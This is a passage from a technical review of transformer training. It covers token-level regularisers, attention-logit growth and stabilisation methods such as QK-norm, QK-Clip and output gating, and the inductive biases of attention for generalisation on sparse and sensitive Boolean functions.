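|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Mask 15% of tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
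| Replace 15% with random tokens | 3.841 | 28 |
| Reverse half the sequences | 3.910 | 32 |
| Sometimes predict a token further ahead | 3.870 | 60 |
| Replace 5%, reverse half and predict further ahead | 3.805 | 68 |

Random replacement worked better than masking, possibly because a mask shows where information is missing, whereas the model has to detect which tokens have been replaced. Combining methods could also be counterproductive. Replacing 15% of the tokens while training the model to predict further ahead gave a loss of 3.995, barely better than making neither change.

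The best combination lowered the loss by 0.21, but weight decay stayed at 0.033 throughout. Kim and colleagues found that a weight decay of 0.8 was best for a model of the same size, although with more data. Stronger weight decay might therefore have produced much of the same gain.

### Dropout compared with weight decay

*Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several regularisers in continued pretraining, where a finished model trains further on specialised text. The models trained on 20 million tokens of mathematics mixed with general text. The token budgets imply about 90 passes through the mathematics for the smallest model and 30 for the other two.

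Their own method, EntroDrop, hides tokens that the original model could easily predict. With repeated training, the loss on these tokens stayed near zero while the loss on unpredictable tokens began to rise. EntroDrop replaces some of the predictable tokens with an average word vector, and more of them as training continues. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
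|---|---|---|---|
| No added regulariser | 44.5% | 54.1% | 50.6% |
| Weight decay | 44.7% | 54.5% | 51.6% |
| Dropout on activations | 45.0% | 54.1% | 51.4% |
| Random token dropout | 44.8% | 54.1% | 51.1% |
| EntroDrop | 45.5% | 55.0% | 51.8% |

Ordinary dropout and weight decay performed about equally, with dropout slightly better in the smallest model and slightly worse in the others. EntroDrop beat weight decay by 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 points. The researchers picked each method's best checkpoint using the same benchmark scores, so a lead of 0.2 points means little. In a similar experiment on computer code, EntroDrop averaged 33.0% and random token dropout 32.9%, so choosing predictable tokens to drop made hardly any difference there.

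Ordinary dropout reduced performance outside the specialised subject. After training on code, the smallest model scored 13.5% for following instructions when trained with dropout, compared with 42.4% with weight decay or no added regulariser.

Hiding more tokens also improved validation loss without improving benchmark performance. When Wang and colleagues raised EntroDrop's maximum masking rate from 0 to 0.4, the lowest validation loss fell from 0.704 to 0.670, but accuracy in mathematics fell from 44.3% to 42.7%. Accuracy was highest at a rate of 0.1.

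## Attention and training stability

Attention makes training easier by shortening the path that gradients travel between distant tokens. A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time, so the gradient from token 100 back to token 1 passes through 99 steps. If each step multiplies the gradient by 0.9, about 0.003% of it arrives, and with a factor of 1.1 it grows about 12,500 times. In the transformer of Vaswani and colleagues, attention links any two positions directly.

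The output at position $i$ is the weighted average $\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$, so the gradient that flows back to the value $v_j$ is multiplied by the weight $A_{ij}$. A weight close to zero passes back almost no gradient. Attention can make training harder because its logits can grow until nearly all the weight falls on one token.

### Why attention divides by the square root of the dimension

The dot product of a query and a key with independent, unit-variance components has variance $d_k$, because each of its $d_k$ products has variance 1 and the variances add. With 64 dimensions, a typical unscaled score therefore has a magnitude of about 8. Suppose a query has only two keys, and let $p$ be the weight on the first. The derivative of $p$ with respect to the first logit is $p(1-p)$. Logits of (8, 0) give $p = 0.9997$ and a derivative of 0.0003. Dividing them by $\sqrt{d_k} = 8$ gives logits of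 (1, 0), with $p = 0.73$ and a derivative of 0.20. The division also makes the logit only an eighth as sensitive to the dot product, but the gradient with respect to the dot product is still about 73 times larger than without scaling.

Vaswani and colleagues noted that additive attention, which doesn't use dot products, outperforms unscaled dot-product attention when $d_k$ is large but not when it is small. This fits the explanation but doesn't test it directly.

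The divisor in scaled dot-product attention is a constant, so it doesn't adjust if queries and keys grow during training. Doubling both makes the logits four times as large. *Alternatives to the Scaled Dot Product for Attention in the Transformer* (Bernhard, 2023) proposes dividing by the sum of the key lengths instead, which would grow with the keys.

### Growing logits and entropy collapse

Each attention layer usually runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads, with separate queries, keys and values. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, measured how evenly the heads spread their weights:

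$$\mathrm{Ent}(A_i) = -\sum_j A_{ij}\log A_{ij}$$

With 100 tokens, the entropy of the attention weights is 4.6 if every token gets the same weight and 0 if one token gets all the weight. In image, speech and translation models, Zhai and colleagues found that very low entropy, which they call entropy collapse, occurred together with an oscillating or diverging loss. When they doubled the learning rate of a well-tuned vision transformer, the entropy fell to nearly zero and training diverged.

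One experiment tested whether low attention entropy causes instability by suddenly multiplying all the attention logits of a vision transformer by ten. At epoch 10, during warm-up, this made the entropy collapse, raised the sharpness of the loss above the stability limit and made training unstable. After the same change at epoch 50, the network recovered but reached a lower final accuracy. Concentrated attention can therefore destabilise training, although a tenfold jump is much more abrupt than the growth in logits during ordinary training.

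Zhai and colleagues also proved how low the entropy can go. Let $\sigma$ be the largest factor by which $W_KW_Q^\top$ can stretch a vector, multiplied by the same factor for $XX^\top$, where $X$ holds the $T$ input vectors. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$,

$$\mathrm{Ent}(A_i) \ge \log\big(1+(T-1)\beta\big) + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{T(T-1)}\,\beta}{1+(T-1)\beta}, \qquad \beta = e^{-\sigma\sqrt{T/(T-1)}}$$

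For 100 tokens, the minimum is 4.6 at $\sigma = 0$, 2.5 at $\sigma = 5$ and 0.05 at $\sigma = 10$. Some inputs and weights reach this minimum, so moderate growth in the weights makes collapse possible.

In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced the growth of attention logits in small language models by raising the learning rate. Every run whose largest logit exceeded 10,000 diverged. They extrapolated from smaller models to predict that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would cross this level at a learning rate of 0.01, and that model diverged. The logits grew because the query and key vectors became longer, not because they became better aligned.

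Wortsman and colleagues saw the same instability when they replaced softmax with a function that treats each logit separately, so softmax saturation can't be the whole explanation. They suspect the cause is the multiplication of queries by keys, which makes logits grow with the square of the weights. Low attention entropy may be partly a symptom of this growth.

### Why attention has no global Lipschitz bound

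A saturated softmax has almost no gradient, yet Zhai and colleagues found that entropy collapse tends to come with large gradients. Both can happen in the same layer. If two keys have logits $sz$ and 0, the first key's attention weight $p$ changes with $z$ at a rate of $s\,p(1-p)$. With $s = 100$, this rate is practically zero at $z = 1$ but 25 at $z = 0$, where the keys tie. Larger logits therefore leave most queries with almost no gradient and give the few near a tie a very large one.

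Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this steepness has no upper limit when the inputs can be arbitrarily large. Their proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. The output for token $i$ is then

$$f_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad P_{ij} \propto e^{a x_i x_j}$$

where $a$ is the product of the query and key weights. At $x_i = 0$ all the logits are zero, so the output is the plain average of the $N$ tokens. Differentiating with respect to $x_i$ at that point gives

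$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i} = a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_N) + \frac{1}{N}$$

With $a = 1$ and tokens (0, 3, −3), the slope at the first token is about 6.3. With tokens (0, 100, −100), it is about 6,667. The slope grows without bound as the other tokens move apart, so no finite Lipschitz constant covers every input.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih suggest that training may become unstable when some inputs are close to zero and others are large. Layer normalisation limits the size of the vectors that enter attention, and attention has a finite Lipschitz bound when its inputs are bounded. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, notes that such bounds grow with sequence length and input size. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) considers the lack of a global bound unimportant in practice, since real inputs are always bounded. This is reasonable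 for a finished model, but during training the weights can still grow, which makes attention steeper just as larger inputs do.

### Why stacked attention loses rank

Attention can also fail by spreading its weights too evenly. If every query gives equal weight to every token, all positions receive the same average and the differences between tokens disappear. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) proves that stacked attention layers with nothing else between them tend towards identical outputs at every position.

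Write the token vectors as a common vector plus a residual $R$ that contains their differences. A common vector adds the same amount to all logits of a query, or the same pattern to every query, so the part that makes one query's weights differ from another's has a size of about $\|R\|^2$. These weights then average tokens that differ only by $\|R\|$, so the differences after the layer are of order $\|R\|^3$. For $L$ layers with $H$ heads,

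$$\|R_L\| \le \left(\frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)^{(3^L-1)/2}\|R_0\|^{3^L}$$

where $\beta$ now limits the size of the weights. If the factor in brackets is 1 and the initial residual is 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and about $7\times10^{-9}$ after three. In the limit all tokens have the same vector, and the matrix that contains them has rank one.

A skip connection prevents the differences between tokens from collapsing because it carries the original differences past the attention layer. Feed-forward layers can slow the collapse by enlarging these differences. Dong and colleagues measured the differences in three transformer models before and after training. The differences vanished rapidly with depth when the models used attention alone, but persisted in the complete transformers.

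"Attention is not all you need" argues that layer normalisation doesn't help prevent rank collapse. Its algebra rescales each feature by the same factor for all tokens, whereas layer normalisation rescales each token separately. Neither operation can raise the rank of the matrix of token representations, but the argument doesn't show whether per-token rescaling slows the approach to rank one.

Once the loss of rank has made all tokens the same, changing the attention weights no longer changes the tokens' weighted average, so the gradients for queries and keys vanish. In entropy collapse, by contrast, gradients tend to become very large.

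### Normalising weights, queries and keys

Zhai and colleagues prevent entropy collapse with σReparam, which replaces each weight matrix $W$ with $\gamma W/\|W\|$, where $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector and $\gamma$ is a learned number. They tried eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warm-up on a vision transformer. The standard version diverged in seven of them, while the σReparam version trained in all eight, even without layer normalisation. It averaged 81.4% accuracy on ImageNet. Its best accuracy, 82.2%, was close to the 81.8% of the standard recipe, so the main gain was a wider range of usable settings.

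Query-key normalisation (QK-norm), a more common method, applies layer normalisation or RMSNorm to each query and key before the dot product. If the learned gains are 1, the normalised vectors have length $\sqrt{d_k}$, so after dividing the dot product by $\sqrt{d_k}$, no logit can exceed $\sqrt{d_k}$, which is 8 for 64 dimensions. In Wortsman and colleagues' experiments, QK-norm allowed a model with 1.2 billion parameters to train at a learning rate of 0.3, while the highest usable rate without it fell as models grew.

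OLMo-3, a language model, normalises the queries of all heads together, and likewise the keys, which limits only their combined size. With 32 heads of 64 dimensions, a single head could in principle account for the full length of both the query and key vectors and produce a logit of 256. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a run with this kind of normalisation in which a few heads dominated, the logits kept growing and the gradients eventually spiked. Normalising each head separately stopped the growth.

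Learned gains can also let logits exceed the limit. In *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), a report on a model that makes predictions from tables, the gains and a separate query scale kept growing while the training loss stayed nearly constant. The gradient norm rose only later. NVIDIA removed the gains from the released model.

*Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) calls QK-norm widely adopted, and two small language models described in *IMU-1* (2026) and *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) use it.

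### Clipping the query and key weights

Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi K2*, needed a different method because they considered QK-norm unsuitable for their language model, which has about a trillion parameters. The model uses multi-head latent attention, which saves memory at inference by not storing the full keys. They trained it with Muon, an optimiser that gives updates equal strength in all directions. In an earlier run with 53 billion parameters, Muon had pushed the largest attention logits above 1,000.

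Their method, QK-Clip, leaves the current training step unchanged and corrects the weights afterwards. If the largest logit $S_h$ in head $h$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, it rescales that head's query and key matrices (the rule is slightly different for latent attention):

$$W_q^h \leftarrow \sqrt{\tau/S_h}\;W_q^h, \qquad W_k^h \leftarrow \sqrt{\tau/S_h}\;W_k^h$$

If the threshold is 100 and the largest attention logit is 400, QK-Clip halves both the query and key weight matrices, which brings that logit back to 100. During the first 70,000 steps of Kimi K2's training, 12.7% of heads needed clipping at least once. After that, no head did. The model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, but there was no matching run without QK-Clip, so it isn't certain that the clipping prevented one.

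Large logits don't always indicate unstable training. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a largest logit of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model that had already been trained. Fine-tuning changed this value by at most 1%, and clipping was unnecessary. Rapid growth during pretraining seems to be a better warning sign than size alone.

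QK-Clip also can't prevent every instability. In *Musec* (2026), small language models trained with Muon and QK-Clip did worse as the learning rate rose, and at the highest rate two of the three models failed to converge. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) makes QK-norm work with latent attention. At a deliberately high learning rate of 0.02, the QK-Clip run diverged at step 884, while the QK-norm run stayed stable.

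QK-Clip is still in use. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a language model trained with Muon. The model's developers checked the logits every ten steps. They set the threshold at 100 for most of pretraining and raised it to 200 for training on long texts.

### Gating the output

Softmax weights must add up to one, so a head can't simply ignore all tokens. Many heads give most of their weight to the first token, whatever it is, and researchers call this an attention sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, add a gate that lets a head reduce its output instead:

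$$Y' = Y \odot \mathrm{sigmoid}(XW_\theta)$$

Here $Y$ is the head's output, $X$ is the layer's normalised input, $W_\theta$ is learned and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors component by component. Each gate value lies between 0 and 1. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the average of the largest activations in each layer fell from 1,053 to 94.

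The loss also spiked far less often during training. Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller activations reduce rounding errors in the 16-bit arithmetic used for training, but they didn't test this separately. Unlike QK-norm and QK-Clip, the gate doesn't limit the attention logits, so it addresses a different problem.

### Lower loss or a wider range of learning rates?

A method does more than stabilise training if it lowers the loss at a learning rate where the network also trains well without it. The evidence that QK-norm does this is mixed. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) compares a model with 360 million parameters with and without QK-norm. At a learning rate of 0.00003, the loss was slightly lower without QK-norm. At 0.001, the loss was 2.496 with QK-norm and 6.334 without it, because the model without it had become unstable.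 This supports the paper's conclusion that QK-norm mainly makes higher learning rates usable.

*Next-Embedding Prediction Makes Strong Vision Learners* (2025) reports that QK-norm improved both stability and final accuracy in an image model, but the accuracy gain may have come only from the better stability. QK-norm may also have a drawback, because it removes information about the length of each query, which controls how sharply the query concentrates its attention. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* proposes a bounded encoding that retains this information, and reports lower training and validation loss than with QK-norm or standard attention in models with 190 million to 7 billion parameters.

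QK-Clip appears to have no effect on the loss when training is already stable. Bai and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model without QK-Clip and with it at a strict threshold of 30, and the loss curves were almost the same.

Gating has the strongest evidence of lowering the loss. The table shows Qiu and colleagues' test perplexities for models with 1.7 billion parameters. They made the feed-forward layers of the gated models narrower to keep parameter counts equal.

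| Layers | Training tokens | Peak learning rate | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 400 billion | 0.0040 | 7.499 | 7.404 |
| 28 | 3.5 trillion | 0.0045 | 6.180 | 6.130 |
| 48 | 400 billion | 0.0040 | 7.421 | 7.288 |
| 48 | 400 billion | 0.0080 | 9.195 | 7.325 |
| 48 | 1 trillion | 0.0053 | 7.363 | 7.101 |
| 48 | 1 trillion | 0.0080 | diverged | 7.078 |

The gated model's cross-entropy loss was 0.01 to 0.04 lower than the plain model's in all four settings where the plain model converged normally. Raising the learning rate further hardly improved the gated model. Qiu and colleagues also stabilised the 48-layer plain model at a learning rate of 0.008 by normalising the output of each branch, and its perplexity was 7.407, almost the same as at the lower rate. Being able to use a higher learning rate therefore explains little of the gate's advantage. Stability may still explain some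 of it, since the plain model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens had loss spikes even at its usual learning rate.

Experiments on the 15-billion-parameter model suggest another cause. Its perplexity was 6.026 without a gate and 5.761 with one after the attention step. A gate after the layer's final matrix barely helped, giving 6.017. Without a gate, the value matrix and the final matrix act as a single linear map for each head, whose rank can't exceed the head's dimension. A gate between them makes the map nonlinear, so the layer can compute functions it couldn't before. Simply normalising each head's output at that point also lowered perplexity, to 5.847. The number of added parameters doesn't explain the gain. A version with one gate value per head reached 5.792 with only 1.6 million extra parameters, while adding 400 million parameters elsewhere gave 5.964.

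## Attention and generalisation

Attention changes which functions a network can compute, and which of them need only small weights or few training examples. Dropout and weight decay leave the set of possible functions unchanged and penalise some of them. Attention therefore affects generalisation through an inductive bias. Whether this bias helps depends on the task and on the architecture that attention replaces.

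### Rules that depend on a few tokens

Suppose the correct label for a sequence of $T$ bits is 1 only if three particular bits, at unknown positions, are all 1. A network learning this rule has to find the three positions and ignore the rest. In *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021) showed why attention suits rules of this kind.

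A single attention head can compute this rule. Each token's vector contains its bit and a code for its position, and the codes for different positions are nearly perpendicular. A suitable query then gives the three relevant positions a logit of $a$ and all others a logit near zero, so the share of attention on the three is

$$\frac{3e^a}{3e^a + T - 3}$$

With $T = 400$, a logit of 9.5 puts 99% of the attention on the right tokens. The head's output is then within 0.01 of the average of the three bits. That average is 1 if all three bits are 1 and at most 2/3 otherwise, so a threshold of 0.8 gives the label. With $T = 4{,}000$, the logit only has to rise to 11.8.

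A feed-forward network after the head makes other rules possible. It can compute the number of ones from the average and determine whether that number is odd. An arbitrary rule on $s$ bits can require several heads and a feed-forward network that stores $2^s$ cases, so the construction is practical only for small $s$. Edelman and colleagues call this combination sparse variable creation, because attention picks out a few inputs and the feed-forward network computes a new variable from them.

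They also proved that an attention head needs few examples to generalise, provided its weights and token vectors are bounded in size. The proof counts how many noticeably different functions the head can compute, and the crucial step is a property of softmax. If no logit changes by more than $\delta$, the attention weights change by at most $2\delta$ in total, however many tokens there are. Approximating each logit well is therefore enough to approximate the whole head, and the cost of doing so grows only with the logarithm of the number of tokens. With $n$ training sequences, the generalisation gap is at most about

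$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(nT)}{n}}$$

up to smaller logarithmic factors, where $c$ depends on the width and the weight norms. With 10,000 sequences, increasing the context from a thousand tokens to a million raises this bound by only about 20% if $c$ stays the same.

Sample complexity is the number of examples needed to reach a given test error. For the three-bit rule, it grows at least logarithmically in $T$ for any learner that starts without information about the positions. There are about 10.6 million ways to choose 3 positions out of 400, and each label provides at most one bit of information, so identifying the right positions takes at least 24 examples. With 4,000 positions, it takes at least 34.

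Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on the three-bit rule with random bits and found that the number of examples needed did grow more slowly than $T$. With 400 bits, a run on 100 examples overfitted, while one on 200 learned the rule. A network that always answers 0 is already right 87.5% of the time on this task, so a run can have high accuracy without learning the rule.

They also replaced the rule with the parity of three hidden bits, which is whether the number of ones among them is odd. The transformers did no better than guessing for a long time and then abruptly reached perfect accuracy. Every batch was new, so the transformers had no fixed training set to memorise, and the delay came from optimisation. The sample-complexity bound doesn't cover this delay, because the bound assumes that training finds a good fit.

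If the position codes are trainable, the bound's dependence on $T$ can become linear. For deep networks, the bound can grow exponentially with the number of layers unless the weight matrices never stretch a vector. The proof uses layer normalisation to keep the token vectors bounded, and without it the dependence on the weight norms is worse. The theory also doesn't show that gradient descent is more likely to find the sparse solution than others that fit the data.

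### When the relevant positions change with the input

Like attention, a linear model with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights can often find a few relevant inputs at fixed positions. Attention has a clearer advantage when the relevant positions differ from one example to the next.

*When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) studies such a task. Each token contains data and a list of $q$ positions, and the correct output at that token is a function of the data at those positions. For example, if $q = 1$ and the function copies the data, four tokens with data (5, 2, 8, 1) and positions (3, 1, 1, 2) have outputs (8, 5, 5, 2). In an easier version, every token has the same list. If each token's data consists of $d$ numbers, the sample complexities are as follows.

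| Network | Same list at every token | Different lists |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with $q$ heads | almost independent of $T$ | almost independent of $T$ |
| Recurrent network | almost independent of $T$ | at least $T^c$ for some $c > 0$ |
| Feed-forward network | at least about $Td$ | at least about $Td$ |

In the transformer, each head handles one pointer. It compares the pointer with the code of every position and puts nearly all its attention on the position that matches. A single layer with fewer heads than pointers can't learn the task in general, even from unlimited data, although one head is enough if the output is the average of the selected tokens.

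The feed-forward network fails for a reason like the one Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave for linear models. After training with weight decay, its first-layer weights are combinations of the training inputs. With $n$ examples, these weights cover at most $n$ of the $Td$ directions in the input, and the network's output can't depend on the others. In the case that Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues analyse, always predicting zero gives an error of 1, and the network's worst-case error is at least $1 - n/(Td)$. With $T = 1{,}000$ tokens of $d = 10$ numbers each, the worst-case error after training on 5,000 examples is at least 0.5.

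A recurrent network must compress the sequence into a hidden state of fixed size. If every token has the same list, the state only has to keep the few values on that list. If the lists differ, a later token may point to any earlier one, so the state has to preserve nearly everything. The proof shows that the norm of the weights needed to do this grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, whereas memorising a small training set takes smaller weights. A learner that fits the training set with the smallest possible weights will therefore memorise it. Attention's advantage here is entirely a smaller generalisation gap, because the recurrent network can also fit the training set perfectly.

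These theorems describe idealised learners. The transformer theorem assumes that the learner finds the best fit within a limit on the weight norm and is given position codes that already contain the pointers. The researchers expect earlier layers to learn such codes in practice, but don't prove it. The negative result for feed-forward networks assumes random Gaussian inputs and a fully connected first layer, so it doesn't cover convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights at every position.

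Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues also trained all three kinds of network with AdamW on the $q = 1$ task and counted the examples each needed to reach a set test loss. Feed-forward and recurrent networks needed many more examples as sequences grew longer, but recurrent networks came close to transformers on the easier version. Since training was online, the number of examples also reflects how quickly each network trained. The experiment therefore supports the overall ranking but separates optimisation from generalisation less cleanly than the proofs do.

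### Restricting attention to fewer tokens

If attention generalises well because it can select a few tokens, forcing it to select only a few might help further. Fan and Tan (2026), in *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention*, make this argument for sparse attention, which lets each query use only $M$ of the $T$ tokens and is normally a way to save computation. Their bound on the capacity to fit noise is proportional to

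$$\sqrt{\frac{M}{n}}\left(\sqrt{\log\frac{3eT}{M}} + \frac{\sqrt{\pi}}{2}\right)$$

With 1,024 tokens, reducing $M$ from 1,024 to 32 makes this about four times smaller but loses information. In GPT-2, keeping only the 32 tokens with the largest weights discarded 20% of the attention, compared with 63% for a window of 32 tokens and 97% for 32 random tokens.

The bound applies to a much narrower case than the sparse attention used in practice. It assumes that the chosen tokens and their weights are the same for every input, which reduces attention to a fixed weighted average. It doesn't apply to top-$k$ attention, the method that lost the least information in GPT-2, because there each query keeps the tokens with the highest logits, so the choice depends on the input.

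Fixed attention patterns make more sense when the structure of the problem is known in advance. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer Channel Decoders* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers that correct errors in transmitted bits. A mask lets two bits attend to each other only if they appear in the same parity check of the error-correcting code. This gives a tighter upper bound on the generalisation gap than unmasked attention, but it doesn't establish that the actual gap is smaller.

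### A few long strings or many short ones

Transformers often have to process texts longer than any they trained on. This goes beyond ordinary generalisation because the new data come from a different distribution of lengths. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) asked in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* whether it is better to divide a fixed number of training tokens into many short strings or a few long ones.

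Consider the task of deciding whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have appeared. No string shorter than 15 letters can be a positive example, so even an unlimited number of them can't teach the rule. More generally, the transformers in this theory pass through a chain of states and never return to an earlier one. If the longest chain has $C$ steps and each random letter causes the next step with probability at least $1/s$, where $s$ is the size of the alphabet, the chance that a string of length $K$ reaches the end is at least

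$$a(K) = \Pr\big(\mathrm{Binomial}(K, 1/s) \ge C\big)$$

The bound on the error for longer strings is proportional to $1/(n\,a(K))$ for $n$ training strings of length $K$. With two letters and $C = 10$, $a(K)$ is about 0.001 at length 10 and 0.59 at length 20. Doubling the length from 10 to 20 therefore cuts the number of strings needed for the same bound by a factor of about 600, and the number of tokens by a factor of about 300. Doubling it again to 40 cuts the number of strings by less than half, so the total number of tokens increases.

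The results matched this pattern on three families of tasks when the researchers tested transformers on strings five times as long as the training strings. They kept only runs with perfect training accuracy, so the differences in test accuracy can't come from a worse fit to the training data. The size of the trained network mattered less than the theory predicts.

The main theorem doesn't cover positional encodings, although an extension allows attention heads that attend only to nearby tokens. The theorem also omits layer normalisation and assumes fixed-precision arithmetic, in which the set of available numbers doesn't grow with the length of the input. It replaces gradient descent with idealised learners, one of which draws random weights until they fit the data. The constants are too large to give realistic numbers for a particular model. The theory describes how transformers generalise,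 but it doesn't compare attention with other architectures and so doesn't show how much attention contributes.

### A preference for functions that change little

Rules with few relevant tokens have low sensitivity, which means that changing one input rarely changes the output. For a function $f$ of $T$ bits, the normalised sensitivity is

$$S(f) = \Pr\big[f(x) \ne f(x^{\oplus i})\big]$$

where $x$ is a random string and $x^{\oplus i}$ is the same string with a randomly chosen bit $i$ flipped. With 40 bits, a function that copies one bit has a sensitivity of 0.025, and the parity of four bits has 0.1. A typical random function has about 0.5. The parity of all 40 bits has the maximum of 1, because every flip changes the answer.

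*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers with LSTMs. When weights were drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, the transformers were far more likely than the LSTMs to compute functions of low sensitivity. With the usual initial weights, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was only somewhat lower.

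This bias persisted through training. Both networks reached zero training error on 1,000 strings with random labels, but the transformers learned less sensitive functions. Since both fitted the data equally well, the difference comes from inductive bias. This result doesn't show that transformers generalise better, because random labels on new strings can't be predicted from the training data.

Tests with real rules do show a difference in generalisation. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained both networks on 30,000 strings of 40 bits, tuning the learning rate and size of each:

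| Rule | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of 4 hidden bits | generalises well | 100% training accuracy, about 50% on new strings |
| Parity of all 40 bits | struggles even to fit the training data | generalises well |

On the sparse rule, the LSTM fits the training data but does no better than guessing on new data, so attention's advantage there is a smaller generalisation gap. The transformer's failure on the full parity is instead a problem of optimisation.

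When 5% to 20% of the training labels for the sparse parity were wrong, the transformers still typically fitted only the correct ones and made no errors on clean test data. With 10% wrong labels, for example, training accuracy settled at 90% and test accuracy at 100%. In some runs, the transformers fitted the wrong labels too after much longer training.

This advantage has limits. With only 1,000 examples, the transformers overfitted in every run, and Bhattamishra and colleagues couldn't get good results when five of the 100 bits were relevant. On related tasks with strings of varying length, LSTMs and transformers performed about equally. On two sets of reviews labelled by sentiment, transformers did not consistently learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs. The researchers also caution that low sensitivity doesn't directly explain the transformers' success on sparse parity. Finally, the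 comparison doesn't isolate attention's effect, because LSTMs and transformers differ in many other ways.

### Why parity is hard

An attention head that spreads its attention evenly over 40 bits outputs the share of ones. To compute parity from this, the next layers must give one answer at 20/40, the opposite at 21/40 and the first again at 22/40. With 1,000 bits, the answer must alternate every 0.001, and a slight change in the weights can misclassify many strings. Majority, which asks whether more than half the bits are 1, needs only one threshold, so the same change affects only strings that are nearly balanced.

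Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that if a transformer computes a highly sensitive function of long inputs, nearby settings of its weights usually compute different and much less sensitive functions. Parity is such a function, so its loss minima are sharp and isolated. In their experiments, the loss around the trained transformers became steeper as inputs got longer for parity, but not noticeably for majority.

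Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, studied how much of the weight space such functions occupy. They proved that a randomly initialised transformer almost surely computes a function with some low-sensitivity strings. Parity has no such strings, and the region of weights that compute it is so small that random initialisation will almost certainly miss it. They conclude that functions like parity are provably unlearnable. This presumably applies to long inputs, because Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers learned the parity of up to 20 bits.

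According to *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), the sensitivity theory predicts that a function is hard if the average number of single-bit flips that change its output grows in proportion to $T$, as it does for parity. For majority this number grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, and for a rule on $k$ bits it never exceeds $k$. Majority and $k$-bit rules count as easy only in the sense that the theory gives no reason to expect them to be hard. Sparse parity, a rule on $k$ bits, can still be hard because finding the relevant bits takes a long search. The theory also covers only functions of uniformly random bits, and practical tasks usually have much lower sensitivity than parity.

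### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

Convolutional networks have an inductive bias designed for images, because each unit takes input from a small patch and the same weights apply everywhere. A vision transformer has to learn most of this from data. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) found that this was a disadvantage when training on small datasets but not on large ones.

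Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that convolutional ResNets did better than vision transformers when trained on ImageNet alone. After pretraining on about 300 million labelled images, their best vision transformer reached 88.55% on ImageNet, compared with 87.54% for the best ResNet, and used about a quarter of the computation. On subsets of the large dataset, a small transformer did much worse than a ResNet that used similar computation with 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more. They attributed the poor results on less data to overfitting, so the lack of a convolutional bias seems to have widened the generalisation gap. This fits the finding by Liu, Xu and colleagues that stochastic depth improved ViT-B by 4.6 points on ImageNet.

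Attention's advantage at large scale later turned out to depend on which convolutional network it was compared with. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues pretrained normaliser-free ResNets on about 4 billion images. The best reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning, similar to vision transformers pretrained with comparable compute. Attention is therefore not necessary for high accuracy in image classification, even with very large datasets.

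Liu, Xu and colleagues' dropout experiments allow a rough comparison between ViT-T, which uses attention, and Mixer-S, a larger but otherwise similar network without it. When trained without dropout, ViT-T had higher test accuracy and lower training loss than Mixer-S, so at least part of its lead in accuracy came from fitting the training data better.

### Full, linear and hybrid attention

Full attention keeps the key and value of every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. Linear attention avoids this by removing the softmax. In its simplest form, the output for a query $q_i$ is

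$$\sum_{j \le i} (q_i^\top k_j)\,v_j = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} v_j k_j^\top\Big)\,q_i$$

The matrix in brackets has a fixed size, and the model updates it with each new token. If the keys have 64 dimensions, at most 64 of them can be perpendicular to each other. With more keys than that, looking up one value also retrieves parts of others. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues proved that recurrent networks have the same difficulty, since their state must grow with the sequence if any token may be needed later.

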